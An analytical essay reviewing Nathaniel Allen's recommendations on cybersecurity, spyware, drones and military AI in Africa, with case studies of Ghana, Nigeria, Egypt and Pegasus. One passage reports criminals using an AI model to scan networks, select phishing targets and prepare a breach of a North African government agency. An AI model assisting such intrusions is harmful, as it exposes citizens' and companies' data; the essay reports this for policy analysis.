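# Nathaniel Allen's policy recommendations for AI, cyber and technology governance in Africa

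## Who Nathaniel Allen is and what his recommendations rest on

Nathaniel Allen, who usually publishes as Nate Allen, is an associate professor at the Africa Center for Strategic Studies (the Africa Center), a US Defense Department institution in Washington that teaches and studies African security. He writes recommendations on cybersecurity, surveillance, drones and military artificial intelligence (AI) for African governments, armies and regional bodies, and for their foreign partners. He has a doctorate in international relations and African studies from Johns Hopkins University, and his early articles were about the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria and the ethnic make-up of Sudan's security forces. He has also worked at the State Department and the House of Representatives, and advised a US Institute of Peace task force on extremism in fragile states. He holds a research fellowship at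 Stellenbosch University in South Africa.

Allen's employer, the Africa Center, matters to how one reads his advice. It opened in 1999, is funded by Congress, and has mainly African security professionals as alumni. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Africa Center says it aims to be "an objective source of strategic analysis". The purpose stated in the syllabus for its *Emerging Security Sector Leaders Seminar* (2026) includes the phrase "in support of U.S. - Africa policy". These two aims can conflict, most obviously over Chinese equipment or American arms. Allen's articles for outside publishers carry a notice that the views are his own, and the Africa Center attaches a similar disclaimer to its course readings.

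Allen turned to technology in January 2021 with *Africa's Evolving Cyber Threats*, an article for the Africa Center. He wrote about drones in a July 2023 research brief and again in *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025). In February 2026 the Africa Center released *Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces*, a toolkit for armies. Allen led the group that produced it. He told ADF, in *Toolkit Offers Way to Navigate AI* (2026), that the project began in 2023, when interest in AI among the alumni jumped after the release of ChatGPT.

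The Africa Center's teaching changed emphasis over time. Its cyber programme was meant to foster dialogue and trust between security officials, civilian authorities and companies. Its Strategic Technologies Program has three objectives: awareness of new technology, education for defence leaders in applying it, and help in finding affordable products. Civilian oversight is not one of these objectives, although it is central to Allen's earlier writing.

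### Four threats

Allen describes the dangers he has in mind most fully in a December 2022 report he wrote with Matthew La Lime, a historian then at the Africa Center, and Tomslin Samme-Nlar, an engineer who co-founded a digital policy organisation in Cameroon. The publisher, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime in Geneva, had approached them to write it.

Allen, La Lime and Samme-Nlar (2022), in *The Downsides of Digital Revolution*, start from how computer attacks work. Virtually every attack targets a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, or more than one of these. Stealing a password breaks confidentiality, altering or deleting data breaks integrity, and flooding a server with traffic denies access to the people entitled to use it. Ransomware does the last two, since it encrypts files and so locks their owners out. Every network a country builds has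 these weaknesses. Allen and his co-authors argue that low connectivity had shielded Africa from the worst attacks, but that attacks have risen along with internet use in cities such as Nairobi, Lagos and Casablanca. The other half of their argument is that malware is cheap to copy once written, and that smugglers and insurgents can now afford drones that only the most advanced armies used to fly.

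From this they derive four kinds of threat. They define organised crime as criminal enterprises that profit through computers. Their main example is SilverTerrier, a loose network of Nigerian fraudsters that began to form in 2014 out of older advance-fee gangs. Its members practise "business email compromise", sending deceptive emails, often with malware attached, to get inside a firm's correspondence and trick it into handing over money. Allen and colleagues put the network's attacks in 2019 at more than 2.1 million and its takings that year at about $3 billion. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the descriptions of them are inconsistent. Allen and colleagues describe the $3 billion as a single year's revenue in one place and as losses, with no year given, in another. They call the network's 480 or so members "hacking groups" in one passage and "threat actors" in another,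 while Allen's 2021 article referred to several hundred individuals.

Critical infrastructure sabotage is any attempt to weaken or destroy the systems that a state or its economy depends on. The most serious African case in the report is the July 2021 ransomware attack on Transnet, South Africa's state-owned port and rail operator, which slowed shipping at all the country's major ports for over a week. The authors acknowledge that few if any such attacks in Africa have a confirmed state sponsor.

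Espionage means penetrating a system to extract protected information. The authors discuss China at length, which built the African Union's headquarters and, after 2012, transferred data from its servers to Shanghai. They give as much space to African governments that have bought their own spying tools, mostly from Chinese, Israeli and European companies. Their chapter on espionage contains no case of American spying, which is relevant given where two of the three authors worked.

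The last of the four, armed conflict innovation, is the use of digital technology to organise violence. It includes recruitment videos, bombs triggered by mobile phones, and the drones that both sides flew in Libya's civil war.

The boundaries between the framework's categories are loose. In June 2020 Cyber Horus, an Egyptian hacking group, broke into Ethiopian government websites and threatened war over the filling of a dam on the Blue Nile. Allen and colleagues list the attack under both organised crime and sabotage, though their definition of organised crime includes profit and they describe none from this attack. Sorting threats by type of act also leaves open who commits them. The framework includes governments both as victims of espionage and as spies on their own citizens, so a recommendation that simply strengthens a government's powers could reduce one danger while increasing another.

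### How good the evidence is

Allen and colleagues based the report on a review of scholarship on cyberspace and national security, followed by academic work, news articles and grey literature (reports that companies, agencies and think tanks issue themselves) on Africa. They admit that public information on many of the threats is scarce, which makes some of their conclusions tentative. Where they lack statistics, they use illustrative cases without explaining how they chose them. A case like Transnet shows that this kind of attack can happen and cause harm, but not how often such attacks occur or whether they are growing faster than internet use.

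Underreporting makes this worse. In 2021 Allen wrote that 96 percent of cyber incidents in Africa go unreported or unresolved, and the 2022 report cites a 2017 study by the cybersecurity firm Serianu for a similar finding. If that is roughly right, the known cases are a small and probably unusual sample. Several other numbers also come from security companies. Unit 42, the research arm of one of them, estimated that about half of the people behind business email compromise are in Nigeria. These companies see the attacks on their own customers, and because they sell protection, they can benefit when the threat looks large.

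The authors are careful not to claim more than their evidence supports. They collect many anecdotes about criminals who use mobile money and cryptocurrency, but say that the overall effect on organised crime is hard to assess and that most traditional criminals in Africa still seem to prefer cash. The framework is more useful as a list of things a government should look for than as a measure of how much each one matters.

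### Two premises

Allen's advice also rests on two general beliefs that he had stated before the 2022 report. One is that a technology's effects depend on the political context in which people use it. In *The promises and perils of Africa's digital revolution*, a March 2021 Brookings essay, he wrote that the revolution's legacy would be "determined not by technology, but by how it is used". His evidence includes Nairobi, where the authorities installed an AI surveillance system in 2014. Reported crime fell over the following year and then rose above its earlier level. Allen reasoned that cameras cannot remove the political and economic causes of crime. The Nairobi figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because there is no comparison city and reported crime can change for other reasons.

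He later applied a similar idea to war. *Digital Technology, Strategic Adaptation, and the Outcomes of Twenty-First Century Armed Conflict* (Allen, 2025) compares Ukraine, Nigeria and Somalia and finds the same cycle in each: one side gains from a technology, the other adapts, and the gain shrinks. In Nigeria, Boko Haram used mobile phones to coordinate its attacks. The government made phone registration compulsory in 2011, which let the security services use the networks for intelligence, and in early 2012 they caught several commanders. The group then damaged 150 phone masts and base stations. In 2013 the army shut down the networks in the worst-hit states for three months, and attacks fell. Boko Haram moved to face-to-face meetings, satellite phones and a forest headquarters, and survived.

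All three of these wars were stalemates, however, so they cannot show how often technology decides a war. Allen's own work includes a counterexample, a Turkish drone that he and his colleagues in 2022 called "decisive in shifting the course" of the fighting in Libya. In 2025 he concluded only that digital technology alone may not bring victory where both sides have adapted. That is still a reason for a finance ministry to doubt a salesman who promises that a surveillance system or a drone fleet will end an insurgency.

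The other premise concerns the security sector, meaning a state's armed forces, police and intelligence services and the bodies that direct them. Security sector governance is the principle that these forces should act under law, civilian authority and outside oversight. Allen holds that cyber policy has to follow this principle, a view that comes from work on military aid. *Why Security Sector Governance Matters in Fragile States* (Kleinfeld and Allen 2019) uses the Iraqi army as its main case. The army had received about $25 billion in security assistance, yet in June 2014 it fled Mosul when Islamic State attacked, despite outnumbering the attackers by more than 30 to one. Kleinfeld and Allen blamed sectarian divisions, corruption and patronage, which American training and weapons had not addressed.

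In January 2021 Allen applied the same argument to cybersecurity. He wrote that vague information security laws let governments track opponents and silence critics, and that private companies have much of the technical skill a country needs. For both reasons, he wanted civilian authorities to lead and outsiders to have a say. The 2022 report quotes Abdul Hakeem Ajijola, who chaired the African Union's group of cybersecurity experts, as saying that security agencies should have a "central role, but not exclusive role" in making policy. Ajijola pointed out that a telecom company's technicians may find and fix a problem at much lower cost.

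Part of this premise has direct support. Uganda, for example, reportedly used its camera network to identify and arrest more than 800 activists during the protests of 2020, the sort of abuse that oversight exists to prevent. The claim that cyber defence works better under good governance is an analogy from ground combat, and Allen has not tested it across countries. Rwanda does not fit this claim well, because its government has evidently built capacity without accepting much restraint. In 2021 Allen named it as one of only three African countries in the top 50 of a UN agency's index of commitment to cybersecurity. Yet its cyber agency is part of the president's office, and the 2022 report lists Rwanda among the heaviest reported African users of the Israeli spyware Pegasus. The index measures commitment, so Rwanda's networks may be less secure than its rank suggests.

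Kleinfeld and Allen had already conceded that Washington will make little progress with governments that think repression or corruption in the security forces is essential to keeping power. This bears on all of Allen's later advice, because those governments are among the ones he now asks to write tighter surveillance laws and include critics in discussions.

### Six audiences

Allen and colleagues direct 22 recommendations at six groups, using a few terms that need defining. A national cybersecurity strategy is a government document that sets goals for cybersecurity and assigns tasks, agencies and money. It is multi-stakeholder if the government makes it with the private sector, universities and civil society. Critical information infrastructure means the computer systems and networks whose failure would badly harm a country's security, economy or public health. Allen and colleagues say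 every state should include at least its government, military, telecommunications, finance and transport systems. An incident response team (also called a CIRT, CERT or CSIRT) is a group of specialists who monitor cyber threats and help organisations recover from attacks.

| Audience | Central request |
|---|---|
| National governments | Adopt and fund a multi-stakeholder cybersecurity strategy |
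| Security sector | Defend military and government systems, and leave other tasks to the civilian bodies and companies better suited to them |
| Regional organisations | Support regional and continental incident response teams |
| External actors | Pay for training and African-led projects, and limit sales of surveillance technology to abusive governments |
| Businesses | Protect the critical information infrastructure they run |
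| Civil society | Research, monitor and openly debate government cyber policy |

The authors also urge governments to buy technology from several foreign and local suppliers so that none controls a country's networks. They recommend the Malabo Convention, the African Union's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection, as one route to cooperation against cybercrime. In his 2021 article, Allen called for African diplomats to play a larger part in talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

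Governments and the security sector receive five recommendations each, and the other four groups receive three each. The authors do not rank the 22 recommendations or estimate what any of them would cost. This omission matters for a small state, where the same few specialists would have to draft the strategy, staff the response team and train everybody else. In 2021, Allen put the continent's shortage of certified cybersecurity professionals at 100,000.

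## Building national cyber capacity

Allen wants governments with few specialists to decide in a national cybersecurity strategy what those specialists should do first. Much of his other advice to governments assumes that this strategy exists.

### What a strategy has to contain

Allen and colleagues' 2022 report sets minimum requirements for a national cyber strategy. The strategy should assess the threats the country faces, set goals, and assign tasks and money. Drafting needs its own fixed budget, and senior politicians have to back it so that the division of responsibility is clear. Officials from the agencies that will carry out the strategy, rather than outside consultants, should write it in consultation with companies and civil society. The government should then publicise the strategy widely and update it routinely.

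In a March 2022 article for the Africa Center, Allen and Ajijola, the African Union expert quoted above, had already assessed existing strategies against a similar list of five essentials: a threat assessment, a plan of action with concrete goals, a timeline, assigned responsibilities and allocated resources. Of the 17 African countries that had a strategy at the time, they judged that only Eswatini, Kenya and Senegal had included all five. Fewer than half of the strategies contained a threat assessment, and fewer than half allocated resources.

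Nigeria's 2021 strategy lacked a budget but had the other four elements, and Ajijola and Allen called it exemplary in many ways. The government had not coordinated spending across the key sectors, which was partly why it was late in setting up the coordination centre meant to run the programme.

Ajijola and Allen also recommend updating strategies every five years. But experts widely regard the five countries that had gone longer than that without an update (Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, South Africa and Uganda) as among the most capable on the continent. Kenya's strategy was complete but out of date. Ajijola and Allen call the pattern ironic and warn that these countries will probably fail to adapt. The countries may have become capable for other reasons, such as strong banks and telecom companies, and a current strategy may matter less than the advice implies. The article has no comparison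 that would settle this.

Two smaller proposals are easier to accept. The first is to keep the document short and free of jargon, because senior policymakers tend to write for each other, but mid-level civil servants have to carry it out. The second is for parliaments to pass laws that let regulators adapt quickly, without trying to legislate every detail.

### How many countries have one

In a January 2021 article for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, Allen counted 15 national strategies and 18 national response teams among Africa's 54 countries. By December 2022, there were 18 strategies and 22 response teams.

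The *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU), has the latest worldwide count. It lists 132 countries with a cybersecurity strategy, up from 107 in 2020, and nine of the newcomers are in ITU's Africa region. Adding those nine to the 17 strategies that Ajijola and Allen counted, also from ITU data, gives roughly 26, or just under half the continent's countries. The true number could be higher, because ITU groups Egypt and its North African neighbours with the Arab States. National response teams exist in 139 countries, including 89 percent of high-income countries but only 46 percent of low-income ones.

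These will remain the newest figures until the next edition, which ITU expects to publish in late 2027 after collecting data between August and December 2026, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026).

Africa has moved in the direction Allen wanted, but it is much less clear how far this has made anyone safer, because the index records whether a measure exists without assessing its quality. Only 85 of the 132 strategies include an action plan, stakeholder engagement, protection of critical infrastructure and a process for managing the strategy over its lifetime. Egypt scored full marks in every category, yet EnterpriseAM, a business news service, describes the country's power grid, banks and transport as under constant attack and still vulnerable. The index also does not count specialists, so it cannot show whether the shortage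 of 100,000 that Allen cited in 2021 has shrunk.

### Ghana's example

Allen's preferred model is Ghana. He wrote about it with Kenneth Adu-Amanfoh, a former official at Ghana's telecommunications regulator who now chairs a digital rights organisation. Adu-Amanfoh and Allen (2023), in *Learning from Ghana’s Multistakeholder Approach to Cyber Security*, begin with President Nana Akufo-Addo's decision about which ministry would implement the 2015 strategy he inherited when he took office in 2017. The ministries of national security and foreign affairs both wanted the job, but he gave it to the Ministry of Communications, which had drafted the strategy. There was also a worry that if security officials dominated, the public would trust the system less and other agencies would find it harder to cooperate.

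The government then built three layers of institutions. A council of ministers, chaired by the communications minister, makes the major decisions. Below it, a joint committee of government departments and agencies, with advice from outside government, oversees implementation, and each member can enforce the strategy in its own agency. A centre that became the Cyber Security Authority in 2021 does the daily work and houses the national response team. Banking, government, telecommunications and national security each have their own response team, which knows the sector's systems and the people who run them. The authority also licenses cybersecurity firms, and in January 2023 it began auditing the owners of critical information infrastructure, as ADF Magazine's *Ghana Provides Cybersecurity Model as Threats Multiply* (2023) reported.

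The most concrete result comes from banking. In 2018 the Bank of Ghana issued a directive that encouraged commercial banks to report incidents and devote staff and equipment to security. Cases of cyber fraud fell from 174 that year to 28 in 2020. The central bank and industry representatives credit the directive, and they may be right. But Adu-Amanfoh and Allen report that only 35 percent of banks fully complied, and that new weaknesses have appeared in mobile banking, where regulators are struggling to catch up. Some of the fraud could have moved there.

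Ghana also rose from 89th to 43rd in the ITU index in three years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because countries score higher on it for setting up the kinds of institutions that Ghana set up. Adu-Amanfoh had also helped develop the policy that the article praises.

Foreign help was also important. An American government programme supported the drafting of the strategy, the World Bank helped with equipment for the response team, and the ministry asked Oxford University to assess the country's capacity in 2018. This is in slight tension with the rule against outside drafters, although supporting local authors is different from writing the text for them. In its case study, the World Bank attributes Ghana's success partly to commitment from the head of state and ministers, which helped secure funding, and partly to giving clear responsibility to a single office with deep technical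 expertise. A country that copied Ghana's committees without the political backing might gain very little from them.

### Egypt, Nigeria and leapfrogging

*‘Leapfrogging’ or ‘lagging’?* (Allen, Hashem and Kolade, 2023), Allen's most academic work on the subject, is mainly about how much one country should copy from another. It compares how Egypt and Nigeria protect their critical information infrastructure. It starts from the observation that the standard approaches come from richer countries that digitised early, and may not match the priorities, needs or problems of countries digitising now.

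In Egypt, the national response team grew from 6 people to 80. In Nigeria, the notable example is the networks through which organisations share information about threats. Expanding a response team and sharing information both build skill and trust, which a government cannot get by adopting a foreign standard. Sharing information is also inexpensive, because one bank's specialists can warn twenty others.

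Egypt and Nigeria are two of the largest countries in Africa, so their examples are of limited use to other countries. A small island state is unlikely to find 80 response specialists or be able to pay them. The number of specialists also does not show that attacks on Egypt do less damage than they used to.

Ghana's experience gives some support to the case against copying. Adu-Amanfoh and Allen blame the banks' poor compliance largely on onerous demands, which were meant to bring them up to international standards. A simpler directive might have got more banks to comply. But fraud fell while most banks had only partly complied, so a demanding standard may still do more good than an easy one, even if banks only partly meet it.

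In *Critical Information Infrastructure (CII) Protection Challenges and Opportunities in Africa*, slides for a workshop in Mauritius, Allen (2024) recommended that countries adopt model laws, policies and strategies for protecting infrastructure. This is consistent with the comparative study if the models start from African conditions. In practice, that could mean following the 2022 report's advice that each state define critical infrastructure to suit its own level of development and spend scarce resources first on the systems whose loss would do the most harm. The report also recommends including cyber incidents in ordinary national emergency plans, on the grounds that the biggest risks to infrastructure are still physical.

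In the comparison of Egypt and Nigeria, Allen is more doubtful than he used to be about leapfrogging, the idea that a country that digitises late can skip older technology and its flaws. In July 2021, he and Noëlle van der Waag-Cowling, who led the cyber programme at a Stellenbosch University institute, made the hopeful case in Brookings' *How African states can tackle state-backed cyber threats*. They argued that a country with few connected systems has a small "attack surface", so an intruder can reach less and do less damage. It also has little "security debt", the old code and outdated components that are full of known holes and expensive to replace. Its government therefore has a one-off chance to build in security from the start.

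The essay included a caveat about single points of failure. The South African utility Eskom supplies most of the country's electricity and much of the region's, so one successful attack on it could cut power well beyond South Africa. The attack on Transnet came later the same month.

A small attack surface is also temporary, because it grows as a country connects. The argument about security debt could still hold after that, but it depends on people installing the safer technology, and one measure in the ITU index suggests that they often do not. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the internet's address system, lets a computer check that the answer it gets about a web address is genuine. In November 2023, 0.43 percent of African providers had implemented it, against 11.28 percent in Europe. This is a single protocol, and adoption is also low in Asia, but a late starter should have found this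 sort of improvement easiest to build in. Countries that digitise late have an opportunity to build in safer technology from the start, but they need skilled people to do it, and those people are in short supply.

### Who should lead

Allen has given more than one answer on who should lead national cyber efforts. In January 2021 he asked governments to defer to civilian authorities. In the Ghana article he favours a civilian ministry, arguing with Adu-Amanfoh that leadership by a security agency can be costly and ineffective and can damage trust. With Ajijola, he argued that the best coordinator is often an independent authority that answers directly to the head of state, because armed services hesitate to take instructions from civilian ministries and civilians are reluctant to work under military direction.

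The 2022 report found all of these arrangements in use. Telecommunications ministries led in Ghana, Kenya and Mauritius. The National Security Adviser led in Nigeria, the State Security Agency in South Africa, and a cyber agency within the president's office in Rwanda. Allen and colleagues thought politics and bureaucratic infighting explained these choices better than any judgment about what would work.

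Results in the ITU index slightly favour the civilian agencies. Ghana, Kenya and Mauritius are all in the top tier for 2024, according to IPP Media's *Tanzania among role modelling countries in global cybersecurity index* (2024). Nigeria is in the third of five tiers, according to Nairametrics' *ITU lists Nigeria among Tier 3 countries in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024), although it was in the top 50 in the previous edition. But Rwanda is also in the top tier, and its agency comes close to the design that Ajijola and Allen recommended. Rwanda's reported use of Pegasus is a reason for caution about that design, because an agency that answers to the president can make ministries cooperate but depends on the president for restraint.

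There is a serious case for giving security agencies a large role. They are responsible for defending the state against foreign intelligence services, and according to the 2022 report, too many African security leaders treat cyber threats as a matter for software engineers. Ajijola and Allen also thought Nigeria's National Security Adviser managed the drafting of the 2021 strategy well. Security officials and academics ran the secretariat, while companies, civil society and independent experts sat on the drafting committee. Outsiders could comment early, orally and in writing, and the strategy then passed quickly with little opposition. Ajijola and Allen took this as proof that the security sector can play a central role without dominating.

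### Nigeria's infrastructure order

Later events in Nigeria suggest that judgement was too generous. The Cybercrimes Act of 2015 allowed the government to designate critical infrastructure, but the government did not issue an order doing so until 2024. The order gives the National Security Adviser's office the power to designate and protect such systems, and makes it a crime to tamper with them or access them without authorisation.

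*Strengthening National Security with Rights-Based Governance* (Accountability Lab Nigeria, 2025) sets out objections to the order from a coalition of Nigerian digital rights groups. The order leaves "tampering" and "unauthorised access" so broad that a researcher who reports a security flaw, or a journalist who publishes a leaked document, could be prosecuted. There is no public list of designated systems or of the criteria for choosing them. One law requires companies to report incidents to the national response team, another requires them to report personal data breaches to a separate commission, and the order does not explain how operators should do both. The advisory council meant to bring different groups together has been inactive, and security and police agencies dominate its membership.

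The coalition mentions the 2024 arrests of a whistleblower who exposed security flaws and a journalist who had investigated public procurement. It does not link either arrest to the order, so its fear that the order will be misused rests on how the authorities have behaved under other laws. The coalition asks for precise definitions, exemptions for ethical hackers and journalists, a public registry, a way to challenge designations, and observer seats on the council for outside experts.

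Officials could fairly reply that a full public registry would give attackers a list of targets. Publishing the criteria and the sectors covered while keeping individual systems confidential would address much of the objection with less risk.

As Allen advised, Nigeria has at last defined what it needs to protect, but the order departs from his advice on who should do what. The 2022 report gives the security sector a "convening and coordinating role" and leaves companies with the main responsibility for defending networks in telecoms, finance and energy. It also calls for outsiders to take part in every stage of a strategy, including implementation. Nigeria's experience suggests that their part in implementation matters most, since broad consultation on the 2021 strategy did not give civil society a say in how the government later used its powers. In an October 2024 memo to President Bola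 Tinubu, published by ITEdgeNews, Segun Olugbile similarly called for "civilian-centric institutional leadership".

Putting a civilian ministry in charge would not solve Nigeria's other problems, such as training investigators and persuading them to stay. In 2024, parliament amended the Cybercrimes Act to cut the deadline for reporting an incident from seven days to 72 hours, require response teams for individual sectors and provide for a 0.5 percent levy on electronic transactions. On paper, the amended act meets several of Allen's recommendations, including the one on funding. But in *Nigeria's Digital Sovereignty*, Falade and Osho (2026) found that enforcement was weak, coordination was poor and skilled staff were still leaving. Rasaq, Adenomon and colleagues (2026) describe implementation of the act as "sporadic at best".

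### AI-assisted attacks

Nathaniel Allen gave most of this advice before attackers in Africa were making much use of AI. Karen Allen describes their more recent use of it in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its AI model, Claude. Criminals used Claude to scan networks for weaknesses and pick targets for deceptive emails. In the most serious African case, intruders used it to gather information and prepare an attack on the technology authority of an unnamed North African government. The breach exposed more than 300,000 national identity records and data from over 500,000 companies.

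Interpol has warned that 55 percent of reported cybercrime in Africa is AI-enabled. That proportion depends heavily on the definition of "AI-enabled", which may cover anything from a better-written scam email to an AI agent that searches for a way into a computer system. It also excludes unreported crime.

The intruders were looking for the same kinds of weakness as before, so the basic precautions in the 2022 report, such as two-factor authentication and several layers of defence, are still worth taking. But attacks are now faster and more frequent. Attackers can produce tens of thousands of pieces of malicious code, faster than defenders can detect them. Shared warnings are therefore more valuable, and a 72-hour reporting deadline seems slow, because the same attack can reach many other organisations before the first victim has to tell anyone. Allen's advice on sharing warnings is still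 current, but South Africa has yet to follow it. Banks and government bodies there exchange warnings informally, but systematic sharing is slow, and the state coordination centre that the government promised a decade ago does not exist.

The five-year cycle for strategies has aged worse. Ajijola and Allen recognized part of the problem in 2022, when they complained that almost all African strategies described current threats and left countries "woefully underprepared" for advances in AI. Yet under their timetable, a government that adopted a strategy in March 2022 would not have to revise it until March 2027. It could keep its main goals for five years and redo the threat assessment every year, which would cost little. Newer guidance covers emerging risks more fully. According to UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, the latest edition of an international handbook on national strategies,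 to which the African Union contributed, covers emerging technology and supply-chain risks.

Staffing is the harder problem. If attackers automate their work, even a team of 80 will need automated tools because it cannot examine every alert by hand. Ajijola and Allen encouraged the more advanced African countries to support local development of algorithms and encryption, but none of the 22 recommendations in the 2022 report covers how a response team should choose, test or supervise an AI system.

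## Rules for surveillance, drones and military AI

Allen wants due process and outside oversight before the state reads anyone's personal data, because a government that can defend its networks can usually also watch the people who use them. To get a person's messages or location records, an intelligence officer would need a legal reason and permission under a set procedure, and someone outside the agency could check both. Allen also asks lawmakers to define terms such as "disinformation" narrowly, because officials can apply a vague law to almost any critical article. Allen and colleagues want exporting countries to limit sales of surveillance technology to abusive governments.

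The oversight rule needs judges or inspectors who understand what they are checking. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance and war crimes in Africa* reports that agencies sometimes collect surveillance evidence in violation of human rights law, and that many domestic courts in Africa lack the technical capacity to handle the problem consistently. A judge who cannot tell how a system matched a face to a suspect has little choice but to trust the officer who asks for the warrant, so formal due process requirements could change surveillance very little in practice.

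### Spyware and export limits

The strongest evidence for rules like these comes from Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group that gives an attacker full access to the data on a phone. Allen and La Lime reviewed this evidence in *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa* (Brookings, 2021). Journalists had obtained a list of 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus clients were suspected of targeting. It included the numbers of 14 world leaders, half of them African, such as President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and King Mohammed VI of Morocco. Allen and La Lime considered this the first publicly documented sign that African governments were spying on each other digitally.

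The evidence is strongest for Rwanda and Morocco. Amnesty International reported that Rwanda had used NSO software against as many as 3,500 activists, journalists, politicians and diplomats. Rwanda appears to have selected Ramaphosa as a target in 2019. It also watched Kayumba Nyamwasa, a former intelligence chief who lives in exile in South Africa and has survived repeated attempts on his life. Morocco targeted as many as 10,000 phone numbers, including those of dozens of Algerian and French officials.

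The evidence is weaker for Zambia and Mozambique. The research group Citizen Lab suspected both of operating Pegasus but found no infections inside Mozambique. Reports that Zambian officials had used other foreign technology to track political opponents make abuse of Pegasus likely there, as Allen and La Lime say, but this is an inference from the government's general conduct.

A phone number on the list is also weaker evidence than traces of spyware on the phone. Allen and La Lime sometimes don't distinguish between the two. They write that Morocco's intelligence services "appear to have selected" their own king, then describe this as apparently the only confirmed case of a security service monitoring its sitting head of state with Pegasus.

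Most critics of spyware worry about dissidents, but Allen and La Lime conclude from the king's case that security services can also turn it on the civilians who are supposed to control them, which could make a coup easier to organise. They were writing in a year of four successful coups in Africa. The danger is plausible, but they give no example of plotters who used spyware.

Allen and La Lime thought a binding international system of export controls was unlikely, and proposed that technologically advanced countries each ban their own firms from selling to governments that misuse surveillance tools. The US Commerce Department had just put NSO Group on its "entity list", which cuts a company off from American suppliers. They expected this to make business harder for NSO without stopping the wider trade.

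The blacklisting seems to have hurt more than they expected. Feldstein and Kot, who study the spyware industry, say it drove NSO to the verge of bankruptcy. They want Washington to press European countries to set up a parallel list. That could reach a good part of the African market, since three of the five suppliers that Allen and La Lime name were British, Italian or French. It would not reach Huawei, the Chinese company on their list, and they warn that a single willing seller is enough to keep the trade going. Feldstein and Kot also criticise the United States' own permissive approach to tools that extract data from phones, which more than 2,000 American law enforcement agencies have bought.

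Allen and La Lime conclude that African states are responsible for building democratic institutions and overseeing their security services. This has a reasonable chance of working in a country like Zambia, where voters had just removed the president under whom the suspected abuses took place. It is less likely to work in Rwanda, where the people who would have to end the spying benefit from it. Export limits don't stop every sale, but they may be the only restraint available to citizens of countries like Rwanda.

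### The 2022 forecast

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence creeps on to the African battlefield* (2022), Allen and Marian "Ify" Okpali, a cyber policy researcher at the Africa Center, extended his argument from spyware to AI. They counted 14 African countries that used AI for surveillance and "smart" policing. These systems typically classify images, for instance by reading number plates, and search for patterns that might predict crime. Rangers in Malawi's Liwonde National Park used similar software to find out when poachers were most active, such as on holidays and government paydays.

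Allen and Okpali found little hard evidence that any of this reduced violence. Crime in Nairobi, which Allen had already used as an example in 2021, was virtually unchanged since 2014. They also note that poaching rose during the COVID-19 pandemic, but this is poor evidence against the software, because tourism had collapsed and poaching might have risen even more without the software. The number of countries is also out of date. ADF, a magazine published by US Africa Command, still put it at "at least 14" in 2025, so the figure doesn't show how fast the technology has spread since.

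Their most striking case is from Libya, where Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacked the warlord Khalifa Haftar's supply units as they fled Tripoli in March 2020. A United Nations report classed the Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon because it was programmed to attack without a data connection to its operators. Other experts called it a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles until it finds a target.

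Much of this dispute is about definitions. Allen and Okpali compare the Kargu-2, which uses AI to recognise images, with the Harpy, an Israeli munition first made in 1989 that detects enemy radar and dives at it. The Harpy arguably met the usual definition of an autonomous weapon three decades earlier. It is also unclear what happened, because the UN's wording describes what the drones could do but does not establish that any of them chose a target by itself that day.

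Allen and Okpali forecast "a steady evolution in armed conflict" rather than a revolution. They argued that AI cannot remove the causes of a war, just as cameras could not remove the causes of crime in Nairobi, and that it cannot end corruption in an army. Remote intelligence and air power help most in pitched battles. They are less useful against insurgents, who hide among civilians, and a government still has to send soldiers to hold territory. Allen and Okpali also expected AI to have little effect where few people are online, and named Somalia and Ethiopia among the countries where less than 20 percent of people use the internet.

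That last argument works for surveillance, which needs data about people, but works badly for drones, which carry their own cameras. By Allen's later count, 93 percent of Africa's recorded drone strikes took place in six countries, including Somalia and Ethiopia.

### Drones

In his July 2023 brief, *Turning off autopilot*, Allen accepted that African armies would add drones to their arsenals. But according to ADF, he urged governments to join regional and global efforts to control the spread of drones and agree on norms for using them. He told Bloomberg that drones were doing "an awful lot of harm to civilians" and that the problem was "how they're used", which is also his view of technology in general.

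By April 2025 Allen was writing of "a revolution in unmanned systems". At least 31 African countries had acquired military drones. Turkey was the largest supplier, with 32 agreements, 28 of them since 2021. Armed groups outside government had used drones in nine countries. The United States carried out the first confirmed drone strike in Africa, in Somalia in June 2011. At least 900 strikes had followed, including 484 in 2024 that killed 1,176 people.

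In Allen's account, drones are devastating against troops who move in the open, depend on long supply lines and have no air defences. Tigrayan forces in Ethiopia were in that position after advancing to within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa, and a counteroffensive with foreign-made drones drove them back. In Somalia, Al-Shabaab adapted to drones by spreading out its fighters, moving to places that were harder to watch from the air, and returning to hit-and-run attacks. Foreign patrons can also cancel an advantage by supplying both sides, as they did in Libya.

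Allen says security forces need ways to detect drones, such as radar and acoustic sensors, and ways to stop them, such as jamming, false GPS signals, net guns and interceptors. He also says they should rewrite their doctrine around the limits of drones and keep effective ground forces, since a drone cannot occupy or govern a town. His advice does not include the norms he called urgent in 2023 or any measure to protect civilians. His death toll does not separate civilians from fighters.

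In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, published in October 2026, Allen (2026) argues that cheaper, more accessible drones have given armed insurgent groups an advantage, and that governments need layered defences, which combine several kinds of protection so that one can catch what another misses. Eighteen months earlier, he had written only that such groups were increasingly challenging the government's usual lead.

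### Did Allen change his mind?

The difference between Allen's 2022 and 2025 assessments is mostly a change of subject from AI to drones. In the 2022 forecast, which was about AI, Allen and Okpali noted that most drones in use had no publicly acknowledged AI-driven autonomy. A human pilot with a cheap aircraft can transform a battle without any AI. Allen also kept his main reservation, still writing in 2025 that drones were "not necessarily decisive to conflict outcomes".

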